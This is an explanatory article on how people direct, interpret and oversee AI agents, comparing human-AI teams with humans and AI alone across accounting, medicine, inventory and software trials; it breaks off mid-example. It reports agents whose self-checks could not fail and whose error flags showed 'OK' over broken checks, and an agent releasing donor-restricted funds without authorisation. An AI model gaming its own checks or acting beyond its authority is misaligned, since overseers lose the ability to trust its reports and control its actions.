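# Human-AI collaboration and the skills needed to direct, interpret and steward advanced AI systems

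## What does it mean to direct, interpret and steward an AI system?

Human-AI collaboration is work to which a person and an artificial intelligence (AI) system both contribute. For most of the history of computing, people did the thinking and used machines to calculate. AI systems now take over whole tasks in programming, research, accounting and other office work, and many writers expect people to spend less time on such tasks and more looking after the systems that do them.

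Directing an AI system means deciding which tasks to give it and setting its goal, limits and permissions. Interpreting it means working out what it did, what its output means and how much to trust that output. Stewarding it means being responsible over time for its use and effects, with the authority to change or stop it.

### AI agents and what they can do alone

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps with little human input. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) explain in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that a basic chatbot produces a single output in response to a query. An agent makes a plan, opens files or runs programs, checks the results and continues from there, often faster than anyone could read along.

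METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures agents by how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks they can complete. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that GPT-4, released in March 2023, could complete software tasks of about four minutes, while GPT-5, released in August 2025, could complete tasks of about three hours. METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November 2026. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

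A model with a one-week time horizon can't be depended on to complete a week of work. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) point out in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that METR's measure is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. On METR's earlier data, the length for 80% success was only about a quarter of that. The tasks also tend to have checkable answers. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

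Finance shows the same unevenness. *MBABench-2.0* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) gave more than 20 agents 101 financial models to build from scratch, the hardest of which would take an experienced modeller about 33 hours. The best agent, which also ran on GPT-6 Astra, passed 16%. A pass required getting every numerical answer right and meeting nearly all of up to 126 quality criteria, and there is no human score for comparison. Among the strongest agents, 85% of the attempts with wrong numbers went wrong because the agent misread instructions or used poor professional judgement, and few because of faults in building the spreadsheet.

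### One set of accounts

Month-end accounting is a good example because it is routine and mistakes in it cost money. In *APEX-Accounting*, Benchek, Bennett and colleagues (2026) built ten fictional companies, each with its own ledgers, invoices and contradictory paperwork, and set agents to work on the books. In one task, the agent had to check how a law firm had recorded costs that it pays on behalf of clients. The firm should record the costs it can recover as assets, since somebody owes it the money, and the rest as expenses.

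The agent compared two ledgers, found a zero balance in both and reported that they agreed. It suggested relabelling three small transactions worth $2,950 in total, but missed $23,500 in contract attorneys' fees that the firm had booked as an expense instead of as recoverable. The agent had found the bills but had not opened the document that settled how to treat them. It took the zero balance as a sign that nothing needed correcting, although the mistake would produce a zero balance.

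Directing comes first, when the accountant decides whether to hand over this reconciliation at all, which records the agent may read, whether it may post entries or only draft them, and when it should stop and ask. In another test case, an agent treated a programme director's report as a donor's written authorisation and released $15,000 that the donor had restricted. A rule to stop and ask for a person's approval before moving restricted money would have caught this. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, call a structured set of such rules, constraints, values and escalation conditions a "normative agenda". Their example is an agent that handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour, where approving every message would defeat the purpose of having the agent.

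But good directions do not guarantee a good result. The law firm's agent had clear instructions to check whether costs of this kind were on the books as assets, and it still got the answer wrong. People therefore also need to interpret the agent's work. An accountant who reads "the ledgers agree" has to ask what the agreement proves, which documents the agent opened and which it skipped. The $23,500 is a silent defect, an error in AI work that the available checks do not reveal. The agent's own checks may not help much. Poeltl and colleagues found agents testing a forecast against the same past figures they had used to compute it, so the test could not fail. In dozens of workbooks, the master error flag could show "OK" while some of the checks beneath it were broken.

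Stewarding covers a longer period. Suppose someone discovers the error in March. Somebody then has to find out whether earlier months contain the same mistake, decide whether the agent keeps its access, change its rules and tell the partners what happened. That person needs to have the authority for all this before anything goes wrong. Baum and colleagues hold that whoever sets an agent to work must answer for what it does, even if they are not at fault, because they had the earlier opportunity to take precautions.

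Benchek and colleagues conclude that agents cannot yet close the books unsupervised. No model completed more than 2.6% of the tasks fully correctly in all eight attempts. Two features of the test qualify that figure. The designers kept company worlds on which earlier frontier models had scored badly, and they left out tasks that need a person's input partway through, so agents had no chance to ask questions as junior accountants routinely do.

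### From tool to replacement

A firm could use the same agent in very different ways.

| Arrangement | What happens at month-end | The person's position |
|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | The accountant does the books and calls on the AI for a formula or a summary | Does the work |
| AI as adviser | The AI proposes how to treat doubtful items; the accountant decides | In the loop |
| Approval of each step | The agent does the work but waits for a yes before every posting | In the loop |
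| Supervision of many agents | Agents close the books of a dozen subsidiaries; one accountant watches and can halt any of them | On the loop |
| Replacement | The agent closes the books and nobody contributes to the individual case | Outside the case |

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, treat autonomy as a decision that developers make separately from capability, so a more capable agent need not have more autonomy. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a simple one has a lot if it runs all day in the background. Their five levels are named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The agent contacts an "approver" only when it is blocked or meets a specified risk, so the user does not approve every step. A "consultant" on this scale is a person whom the agent consults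 while it leads the work, but on one of the other scales collected in *Defining AI Agents* (2026), the consultant is the AI and a person calls on it.

People use "in the loop" and "on the loop" even more loosely. Mitchell and colleagues trace "human in the loop" to three fields, which are aviation, where the person prevents harm; autonomous weapons, where the person authorises an attack; and machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the system. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) defines the terms more clearly, by what happens if the person does nothing. A person is in the loop if the process can produce no effective output without them, and on the loop if it runs by default and they can prevent, change or override the result. The paper compares the first position to a gate and the second to a switch. If the agent's entries wait in a queue until the accountant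 clicks, she is in the loop, however little attention she pays. If they post automatically and she can block them, she is on the loop.

On-the-loop control can also happen at different times. The accountant might watch entries as they arrive, review the log every Friday, or set limits before the agent starts. Baum and Laux count all three as on-the-loop control, though only watching entries as they arrive allows the accountant to stop a particular bad one. One person can also hold several positions at once. In their example, a car asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver objects, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to step in, although the driver may have adjusted the braking settings beforehand.

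Human oversight means monitoring an AI system and being able to correct, override or stop it. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) describes the overseer as a person who typically has the authority to influence the system's operation or effects, and Baum and Laux add that the overseer must be genuinely prepared and able to intervene. Some of this oversight can remain under replacement, as the table defines it. Nobody handles the individual case, but somebody may still set the rules, read the Friday log and answer for the outcome.

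### Better than whom?

Claims that people and AI do better together often don't specify the baseline. Augmentation means a person with AI does better than the person alone. Synergy means a person with AI does better than either the person or the AI alone.

Suppose the accountant working alone classifies 80 of 100 ledger entries correctly, and the agent alone classifies 90 correctly. When the accountant reviews the agent's work, she corrects 4 of its 10 errors but also overrules it on 8 entries that it had right. The team ends with 90 + 4 − 8 = 86 correct entries. This is augmentation, because the team got six more right than the accountant alone, but it is not synergy, because the agent got four more right without her review.

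The team could have achieved synergy. Suppose the accountant, working alone, would have correctly classified 7 of the 10 items the agent got wrong. The two would then have complementarity, meaning they make different mistakes and each could correct some of the other's. If the team always followed whichever of them was right, it would reach 97. The gap between 97 and 86 comes entirely from trusting the agent when it was wrong and doubting it when it was right. Experiments seldom find synergy in real teams either.

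### Licklider and Sheridan

The idea of a working partnership between people and computers predates the machines that could support one. In 1957, the psychologist J. C. R. Licklider recorded his working hours and found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on getting into a position to think, by finding information, converting figures and plotting graphs. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (Licklider, 1960), he proposed that computers take over this routine work while people set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. He expected the pair to work much more effectively than "man alone", which would be augmentation. He also hoped that the pair would process data in a way that no existing computer approached, which would be close to synergy, though only relative to the machines of 1960.

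Licklider did not expect the partnership to last. He thought it "probably not the ultimate paradigm" and was willing to concede the distant future to machines. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would be capable of much militarily significant thinking by around 1980. Licklider took this to leave five years to develop the symbiosis and fifteen to use it, though he added that the fifteen "may be 10 or 500". He qualified even the human role in setting goals with "at least in the early years". He also described an arrangement that he did not regard as symbiosis, in which designers had aimed for full automation and fallen short, leaving operators to do whatever could not feasibly be automated. Some present-day approval jobs look similar.

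Engineers approached the subject more practically. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied people operating underwater vehicles and manipulators remotely, through systems that could do part of the job themselves. The term for this was supervisory control. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, compared it to managing staff: the supervisor gives general directives, and subordinates turn them into detailed action and report back in summary. The supervisor plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the experience. One supervisor can oversee many automated systems. Sheridan and Hennessy also noted that operators act on how trustworthy a system seems, whether or not they are right.

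Planning and instructing correspond closely to directing, and monitoring to interpreting. Stewarding includes intervening, learning and taking responsibility for the system's effects. AI agents complicate monitoring the most. Baum and colleagues argue that checking an agent's every action removes the reason for using one, while looking only at overall patterns reveals some harms too late, so more of the supervisor's work has to happen before the agent starts and after it finishes.

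The 1978 study also introduced a ten-level scale of automation, an ancestor of the autonomy levels now used for agents, according to *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026). Baum and Laux make a good criticism of such scales. At level five the computer acts if the person approves, and at level six it acts unless the person vetoes in time. The scale counts this as a single step, but a supervisor who has stopped paying attention will block every action at level five and allow every action at level six.

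### Three disputes

Researchers disagree about whether people can acquire the skills this work demands. Margondai and colleagues want the human role to move towards specification, verification and oversight, though they concede that labour-market field data barely show such a shift so far. Mitchell and colleagues are more pessimistic, arguing that long use of AI systems wears down the abilities that oversight requires, in which case the work would gradually make people less able to do it.

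A common view is that moral and emotional matters should stay with people because human judgement is embodied, meaning that it draws on bodily feeling, lived experience and having something at stake. But even if people do judge this way, it does not follow that this makes them more reliable. Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's November tests. That is evidence of a present weakness, but it does not show that the lack of a body is the cause.

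The last dispute, between Sheridan and Licklider, is whether people and machines together do better than machines alone. Sheridan wrote in *Automation*, an undated essay, that automation "has not replaced people and never will", and that some combination of people and machines is better than either by itself. Licklider expected that machines alone would eventually do better. In the invented ledger figures, contrary to Sheridan's claim, the accountant and the agent together get four fewer entries right per hundred than the agent alone. Anyone who wants to keep the accountant therefore needs either a better way of combining her judgement with the agent's or a reason other than accuracy.

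## Does a person working with AI do better than AI alone?

In experiments, human-AI teams tend to do better than the person alone but worse than the better of the two partners, as in the invented ledger. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) combined 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers in a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments. All the papers concern generative AI, which produces text, images or other content.

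### The average result

The papers measure different things, such as exam marks, error rates and minutes, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each comparison into a common unit, Hedges' g. To compute it, one takes the difference between two groups' average scores, M₁ and M₂, and divides by the spread of scores within the groups (their pooled standard deviation, SD). A correction factor, J, then shrinks the result slightly, because small samples exaggerate differences:

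g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / SD, where J ≈ 1 − 3 / (4(n₁ + n₂) − 9)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of people in the two groups. Suppose accountants working alone average 80 correct entries, with a standard deviation of 10. If accountants with AI average 85, g is about 0.5, which researchers conventionally call a medium effect.

On average, the teams did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61) but worse than whichever of the person and the AI did better alone (g = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). In the terms defined earlier, they showed augmentation but not synergy.

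The second figure rests on much less evidence. Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, from 54 experiments, include a score for AI alone. Those experiments may differ from the rest, so one can't add the two figures together to get AI's lead over people. The results also vary greatly between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight experiments with unusual results, the shortfall shrank to −0.20.

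The baseline is also demanding because researchers learn which partner was better only after scoring both, while a manager has to choose beforehand. A team can be a sensible hedge for a manager who doesn't know which is better, even if it falls short of synergy. Picking the higher of two noisy scores also tends to overstate the winner's true ability, especially in small experiments, so part of the −0.35 may come from how the baseline is chosen.

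AI agents did nearly all of the review. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol screened 15,495 records, and GPT-6 Astra assessed the 2,403 that passed, selected 420 and extracted their numbers. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 then rechecked 30 papers at each stage. Its judgments matched 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size. This is encouraging, but if one paper in twenty contained an extraction error, a check of 30 would still find none about a fifth of the time. The researchers also checked 30 papers per stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check.

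An earlier study by the same three researchers, done without agents, found the same pattern, which gives some reassurance about the new analysis. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) covered 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). Margondai and colleagues cautioned that those experiments mostly used simple, older systems, so the result might not carry over to current ones, but the new analysis found it again in an almost entirely different set of studies, all with generative AI.

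Two examples from the 2024 study show how much can depend on the person. Both come from one team of experimenters, who used the same interface and participant pool for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI alone was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time, and people with the AI 90%.

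Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to trust it. This fits their wider data, in which human-AI teams beat people alone by g = 0.46 when people were the stronger partner, but fell short of the AI alone by g = 0.54 when the AI was stronger.

### When overriding the AI helps

Some simple algebra shows how good a person's judgement has to be. Suppose the AI answers first, and the person either keeps its answer or changes it. The AI is right with probability a. When it is wrong, the person corrects it with probability d. When it is right, the person spoils the answer with probability f. The team then ends up right with probability

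a(1 − f) + (1 − a)d

The first term covers right answers that the person leaves alone, and the second covers wrong answers that the person puts right. Subtracting a, the AI's own accuracy, leaves (1 − a)d − af. So overrides help only if

(1 − a)d > af

To do better than the AI alone, the person must correct more answers than they spoil. This gets much harder as the AI improves, because there are fewer errors to correct and more right answers to spoil. If a person corrects half of the AI's errors (d = 0.5) and the AI is right 65% of the time, the person must spoil less than about 27% of its right answers. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the limit falls to about 2.6%, or one right answer in 38.

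Another way to write the condition is d/f > a/(1 − a). The right-hand side is the odds that the AI is right, which are about 2 to 1 at 65% accuracy and 19 to 1 at 95%. A person checking the more accurate system must be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong answer as a right one. Overruling the AI less often doesn't solve the problem by itself, since the person will usually let more of its errors through.

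The accountant in the ledger example fails this test because she introduced two errors for every one she corrected. The AI was 73% accurate in both the bird and hotel experiments, so the test was equally strict in both. To reach 90%, the people classifying birds must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's mistakes, and more if they changed any right answers to wrong ones.

The inequality counts all mistakes as equally bad, which they often aren't. If missing an error does ten times as much harm as spoiling a right answer, a person who catches half the errors of a 95% accurate system can spoil up to about 26% of its right answers and still reduce the total harm. This is one reason combining human and AI judgement may be worthwhile in safety tasks even where it lowers accuracy. The person's time also counts against the combination, including time spent on cases where they change nothing.

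### Three trials of medical diagnosis

Medicine has some of the clearest tests, because several trials scored doctors, doctors with AI, and AI alone on the same cases. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues recruited 50 American physicians in late 2023 and gave them an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. All the physicians could use their usual reference sources, and half could also use GPT-4. Graders who didn't know which group an answer came from scored the likely diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, the final choice and the next steps.

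Doctors who used GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors who didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, 16 points higher than the doctors who used it.

GPT-4 had human help even when it was tested "alone". The researchers had refined its prompt, while the doctors wrote their own prompts. Clinicians had also selected and summarised the facts of each case, which is a large part of the work in a hospital. Goh and colleagues warn that their results do not support using such a system for diagnosis without a physician's oversight.

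If poor prompting was the problem, a better design should fix it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Tool to Teammate* with 70 clinicians and the same kind of cases. They set up a version of GPT-4 to make its own diagnosis and comment on where it agreed and disagreed with the clinician's. The clinicians only had to paste in the case and, in one of the two setups, their own answers. Those who consulted the AI first scored 85%, those who consulted it after forming their own view scored 82%, and those without AI scored 75%.

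The redesign produced the augmentation that the earlier trial had lacked, but not synergy. The paper reports the AI's own score as 90% in one place and 87% in another, both above the teams' scores. The difference was not statistically significant, but the comparison included only 30 AI answers, so the trial could easily have missed a real difference.

Everett and colleagues also noticed a flaw in their design. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently first, but when clinicians pasted in their own answers along with the case, its diagnosis seemed to follow theirs, which would keep it from correcting their mistakes.

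A more recent trial used GPT-5. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, gave difficult kidney cases to 97 participants, three-quarters of them kidney specialists. Each participant listed up to three possible diagnoses. Without AI, 37.2% of the lists included the correct diagnosis. The figure was 57.5% with GPT-5's suggestions and 77.1% for GPT-5 alone.

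The doctors in this trial were rarely misled. They started with 69 right answers and changed only one of them to a wrong answer after a wrong suggestion from GPT-5. They were much worse at accepting help. In 178 cases they started out wrong and GPT-5 was right, but they still finished with a wrong answer in 93 of them. Even if GPT-5 was also right in all 69 cases the doctors initially got right, they failed to use at least 38% of its right suggestions (93 out of 247). Under the override inequality, this rate must be at most 30% for doctors to match an AI that is right 77.1% of the time, even if they correct all of its errors.

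| Task | Person alone | Person with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 55% | 69% | 73% |
| Classifying birds (Vaccaro and colleagues) | 81% | 90% | 73% |
| Diagnosis with GPT-4 (Goh and colleagues) | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Diagnosis with a redesigned GPT-4 (Everett and colleagues) | 75% | 82–85% | 87–90% |
| Kidney cases with GPT-5 (Bentegeac and colleagues) | 37.2% | 57.5% | 77.1% |

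The figures for Goh and Everett are marks on a scoring scheme, and the rest are shares of correct answers, so the rows are not comparable.

A trial on treatment decisions, which often have no single right answer, again showed augmentation, with a somewhat better result than the first diagnosis trial. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* reports that 92 physicians worked through five cases. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised their scores by 6.5 percentage points and added about two minutes per case.

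### Ordering stock

Baek, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents for Inventory Control*, did find synergy. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants played a game in which they ordered stock for a shop, earning money on each sale and paying to store whatever was left over. A standard formula suggested how much to order. Each participant was meant to play three rounds, with a different product and a different arrangement each time:

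- The participant saw the formula's suggestion and decided.
- The participant also saw a language model's recommendation, with its reasons, and decided.
- The language model placed the orders, and the participant could send it written guidance every four periods.

On a normalised profit score, the participants averaged 0.466 with the formula only and 0.534 when they also had the language model's advice. The language model scored 0.482 using the formula with no person involved. The researchers calculated that people with the model's advice beat the better baseline, the model alone, by 10.2%.

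The participants seem to have added value by noticing things the model's recommendations didn't account for. In one round, some shipments never arrived, but the formula still counted them as in transit and so ordered too little. The language model sometimes made the same mistake, and participants ordered more than it recommended. In another round, they ordered fewer blazers in summer than the model recommended, and more as autumn approached. The model could reason about such things too, but didn't always do so in the same cases as the participants. Baek and colleagues describe the two as "imperfectly correlated reasoners", which is complementarity in the sense defined earlier.

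A higher average doesn't prove that any one person working with the AI beat both their own solo score and the AI's. If weak participants copied the AI and strong ones ignored it, the group's average could still be higher than that of people alone or the AI alone. To test this, the researchers compared the distribution of scores with and without the language model. Suppose that 80% of people would score below some level using the better of their own judgement and the AI's, but only 20% score below it when working with the AI. Then at least 60% of people must have moved from below that level to above it. The researchers estimated that the minimum share of participants who did better with the AI than either they or it would have done alone was between 30% and 60%, depending on the product.

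These findings warrant some caution. The "person alone" had help from a formula, so the study did not test unaided judgement. When the researchers analysed the three products separately, the average individual gain was clearly positive for only one. They also ran the project's computer-only tests on lighter models, such as Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5 Mini, and a stronger model might leave less for a person to add.

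In the third arrangement, participants gave the language model occasional guidance and scored 0.464, slightly below the model's score on its own. Many people picture future work this way, with a person setting the direction and leaving the details to the AI. Here, it wasted what the participants knew, though Baek and colleagues add that better models or more frequent guidance could change this.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) gives a mathematical explanation of why such cases may be uncommon. In its model, a person and an AI each make a noisy estimate of some quantity. The person knows how reliable their own estimates are and can see how the AI's compare with them, but doesn't know exactly how well the AI's estimates track the truth. If their errors are uncorrelated or negatively correlated, and the AI is at least somewhat informative, the person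 can always do better by shifting their estimate a little towards what the AI adds.

If the errors tend to go the same way, that guarantee holds only when

γ < δ × (the share of variation in the person's estimates that is error)

Here γ is the most that the two sets of errors might vary together, and δ is the least that the AI's estimates might vary with the truth. The more the person and the AI share their mistakes, the better the AI or the worse the person has to be before it is safe to rely on the AI. A person who knew the AI's true quality would not face this limit and could benefit from almost any new information the AI provided.

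Byun and Wilder then compared human and AI predictions on forecasting and social science questions, and found that the errors tended to go in the same direction. Telling the language model to focus on factors that others might have missed weakened this correlation but did not consistently remove it. Their baseline is the person alone, so they are describing an obstacle to augmentation, and synergy is even harder to achieve.

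### Speed

People also use AI to save time, so a human-AI team that is no more accurate might still be worth having if it is faster. In the best-known test, METR's *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 software developers listed real tasks on projects they had worked on for an average of five years. The researchers then randomly chose, for each of the 246 tasks, whether the developer could use AI.

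The tasks took 19% longer with AI. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. They were wrong by about 40 percentage points on work they had just done, which suggests people can't rely on their own impression of whether AI is helping them.

The tools date from early 2025, and the setting was probably hard for AI, since the developers knew their large projects very well and had to meet high standards. METR therefore started a new experiment in August 2025, with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI for the returning developers (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more), so neither result rules out a slowdown (METR, 2026).

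METR calls this newer data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. These were probably the tasks on which AI would have saved the most time. One developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from taking part. Developers who ran several agents at once, or did other work while an agent was running, found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

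METR concludes that the true speed-up is probably larger than the measured one, but that the data are very weak evidence of its size. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* estimates a speed-up of about 20% after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions that its author deliberately chose to favour large speed-ups. The first trial may have had a milder form of the same problem. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, a participant recalls holding back tasks that felt too important or daunting to do without AI.

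Self-reported figures are much higher. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much AI increased the value of their work were lower, at 1.4 to 2 times. METR expected this gap because people with AI take on extra tasks that are quick but not very important. METR's staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been, reported the smallest gains in value of any group.

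All these figures compare people with AI to people without it, so they measure augmentation. Neither of METR's trials had an agent do the tasks without a developer, so they don't measure what the developer adds to the agent's own work. That mattered less in early 2025, when agents could seldom finish such tasks. Agents can now complete much longer tasks, so employers need this comparison too.

### Are the teams just untrained and badly designed?

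Defenders of collaboration can reply that these averages are weak evidence of what skilled people could do in a well-designed team, because most of the participants had little practice with AI and the researchers gave them a poor way of working with it.

In more than 95% of the human-AI systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave advice and the person made the final decision. Only three of the 106 experiments divided the task between the person and the AI in advance. Those three suggest a small gain over the better of the two working alone (g = 0.22), but the result is inconclusive because the interval runs from −0.42 to 0.87. In MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together*, Thomas Malone, who co-wrote the analysis, said that firms should redesign the whole process instead of giving up on collaboration.

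The 2026 analysis offers some support for him. Teams with some division of labour did better than other teams, whether measured against people alone or against the better partner alone (p = 0.031 for the second comparison). This makes sense, because a person who does a separate part of the job has fewer chances to spoil the AI's right answers. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests, so a p-value of 0.031 could be due to chance. The result also shows only that these teams did better than other teams, and they may still have done worse than the better partner alone.

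Other design details affect how much people gain. AI explanations were associated with larger improvements over people alone in the 2026 analysis, but not in the 2024 one. In radiology, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* attributes differences in physicians' performance to the format of GPT-4's explanations. The best evidence of this kind is the redesigned diagnosis trial, in which the better design brought the doctors' scores close to the AI's but not above it.

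The evidence on training is thinner. Bentegeac and colleagues cite a trial by Qazi and colleagues in which physicians in a lower-middle-income country took a course in AI literacy. Those who then used a language model scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for a comparison group without AI, but the trial doesn't show how much of the difference came from the course. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews another trial in which physicians with AI training still followed wrong advice from a model.

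Experience with AI hasn't made a clear difference either. In the first diagnosis trial, doctors who used language models more than once a month gained about 5 points from GPT-4 while the others gained nothing, but the groups were too small to distinguish this from chance. The kidney trial, also small for this purpose, found no reliable difference between frequent users and people who had never used a language model. In the 2026 analysis, crowdworkers, whom researchers hire online for short tasks, gained less from AI than other participants. This suggests experiments on crowdworkers understate how much AI helps professionals, but it doesn't show that professionals working with AI do better than AI alone.

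The inventory experiment does not fit the beginner explanation well. Its participants were playing a classroom game, and they achieved synergy with the usual design, in which the AI advises and the person decides. They seem to have succeeded because they sometimes noticed what the model had overlooked. The kidney specialists had far more expertise in their task, but GPT-5 was so much better than they were at the written cases that they would have done better by accepting its suggestions more often.

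The objection shows that −0.35 isn't a law about human-AI teams. It doesn't establish that skilled teams would beat AI alone, and the override inequality is a reason to doubt that they would. When the AI's accuracy rises from 77% to 95%, the required ratio of d to f rises from about 3.4 to 19, and training would have to improve people's judgement at least that much to keep up. Where it can't, an employer who cares only about accuracy has a case for removing people from individual decisions, as some workplaces have done. None of the three diagnosis trials that scored AI alone randomly assigned doctors to receive training, so how far training could close the gap remains untested.

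## Which new skills have been proposed, and can they be measured?

International bodies, companies and researchers have proposed lists of the skills people need to work better with AI, and the lists overlap a good deal. Tests of those skills are much less developed.

### Four proposals

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and the European Commission wrote the AILit Framework for primary and secondary schools. They released a draft in May 2025, took comments from more than 2,000 people and launched the final version on 18 June 2026, according to Rowe (2026), in *Empowering Learners for the Age of AI*. The framework contains 19 competences in four groups: engaging with AI, creating with it, managing it and shaping it.

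The "Manage AI" group is closest to directing. Pupils learn to decide whether a task suits AI, choose a type of system, break a problem into steps, assign each step to a person or the AI, and monitor the work. In one exercise, the teacher calls out everyday tasks and pupils walk to a corner labelled "AI Only", "AI-Supported", "Human Only" or "Not Sure", then defend their choice. Interpreting comes under "Engage with AI", where pupils check an output against trusted sources and justify accepting, revising or rejecting it.

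Assigning steps this way requires knowing what people and AI are each good at. The framework's background knowledge for pupils includes the claim that AI only simulates ethical reasoning, critical thinking and originality. This is disputed, and beliefs about human strengths can be wrong or go out of date. GPT-5 alone did better on the written cases of difficult kidney diagnosis than participants who were mostly kidney specialists, though few people would have put that task in the "AI Only" corner.

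Rowe adds that pupils should learn when not to use AI. The philosopher Pessin (2026) wants people to ask what every AI enhancement might take from them, such as the slowness and small scale that close friendship depends on. A person could reasonably refuse AI on these grounds even when it is more accurate.

Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller, professors in Florida and Ireland, wrote a more general framework. Dakan and Feller, in *The AI Fluency Framework*, define AI fluency as the ability to work with AI effectively, efficiently, ethically and safely. They made courses on it with Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, and Anthropic's *AI Fluency*, a summary of the terms, describes four competencies:

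- Delegation is deciding what work people should do and what work AI should do.
- Description is telling the AI what to produce, how to approach it and how to behave along the way.
- Discernment is judging the output, the reasoning behind it and the AI's behaviour in the conversation.
- Diligence is choosing AI systems with care, being honest about their part in the work and vouching for whatever one uses or shares.

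A third proposal describes two jobs. *What is the future of work?*, an article published by the World Economic Forum in June 2026, calls the first an "AI work architect", who defines the problem, decides which parts go to AI and sets the data, risk limits and approval points. An "AI steward" then checks the output against actual conditions and decides whether to accept, change, reject, stop or escalate it. For a demand forecast, the architect would set how far ahead to look and how much risk of running out of stock to tolerate, and the steward would decide whether the forecast should change what the firm orders. The article is the opinion of one executive, Ariki Ono, who runs the company Nexgen Japan, and it offers no evidence that dividing the work this way gives better results.

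For *The Work Behind Delegation*, Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026) watched 19 experienced software developers use coding agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes each, then asked them to draw their way of working. The researchers started with Sheridan's five stages of supervisory control and ended with seven: plan, monitor, wait, review, teach, fix by hand and update assets. Assets are the standing instructions and documents that agents use in later tasks.

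Two of the changes come from how agents work. A developer's written plan now also serves as the agent's instructions, so developers teach the agent separately mostly when something needs correcting. Waiting became a separate stage because developers often leave an agent running and do something else. The study describes what these developers do but did not test whether their habits lead to better software.

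| Proposal | Directing | Interpreting | Stewarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| AILit Framework | Decide whether to use AI; split the problem and assign the steps | Accept, revise or reject outputs | Set checkpoints and change who does what; propose improvements to systems |
| Anthropic (Dakan and Feller's competencies) | Delegation and description | Discernment | Diligence |
| Ono | Architect sets scope, limits and decision rights | Steward checks outputs in context | Steward stops or escalates, and passes on lessons |
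| Park and colleagues | Plan and teach | Monitor and review | Fix by hand; update assets |

The proposals agree most closely on directing and interpreting. They differ more on stewarding, and only Ono's gives much weight to who has the authority to decide. Ono's division has a practical problem if different people take the two roles. One developer in Park's study said that in review he looks for the gap between his intent and the result. A steward who did not write the plan would have to work out the intent first.

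### One delegation from start to finish

Suppose a company wants an agent to enter 10,000 supplier invoices into its accounts. The manager first has to choose which part of the work to hand over. Matching an invoice to a purchase order suits an agent, because the answer is in the documents. Whether to pay in full for a late delivery may depend on a promise made over the phone, so a person handles the disputed invoices.

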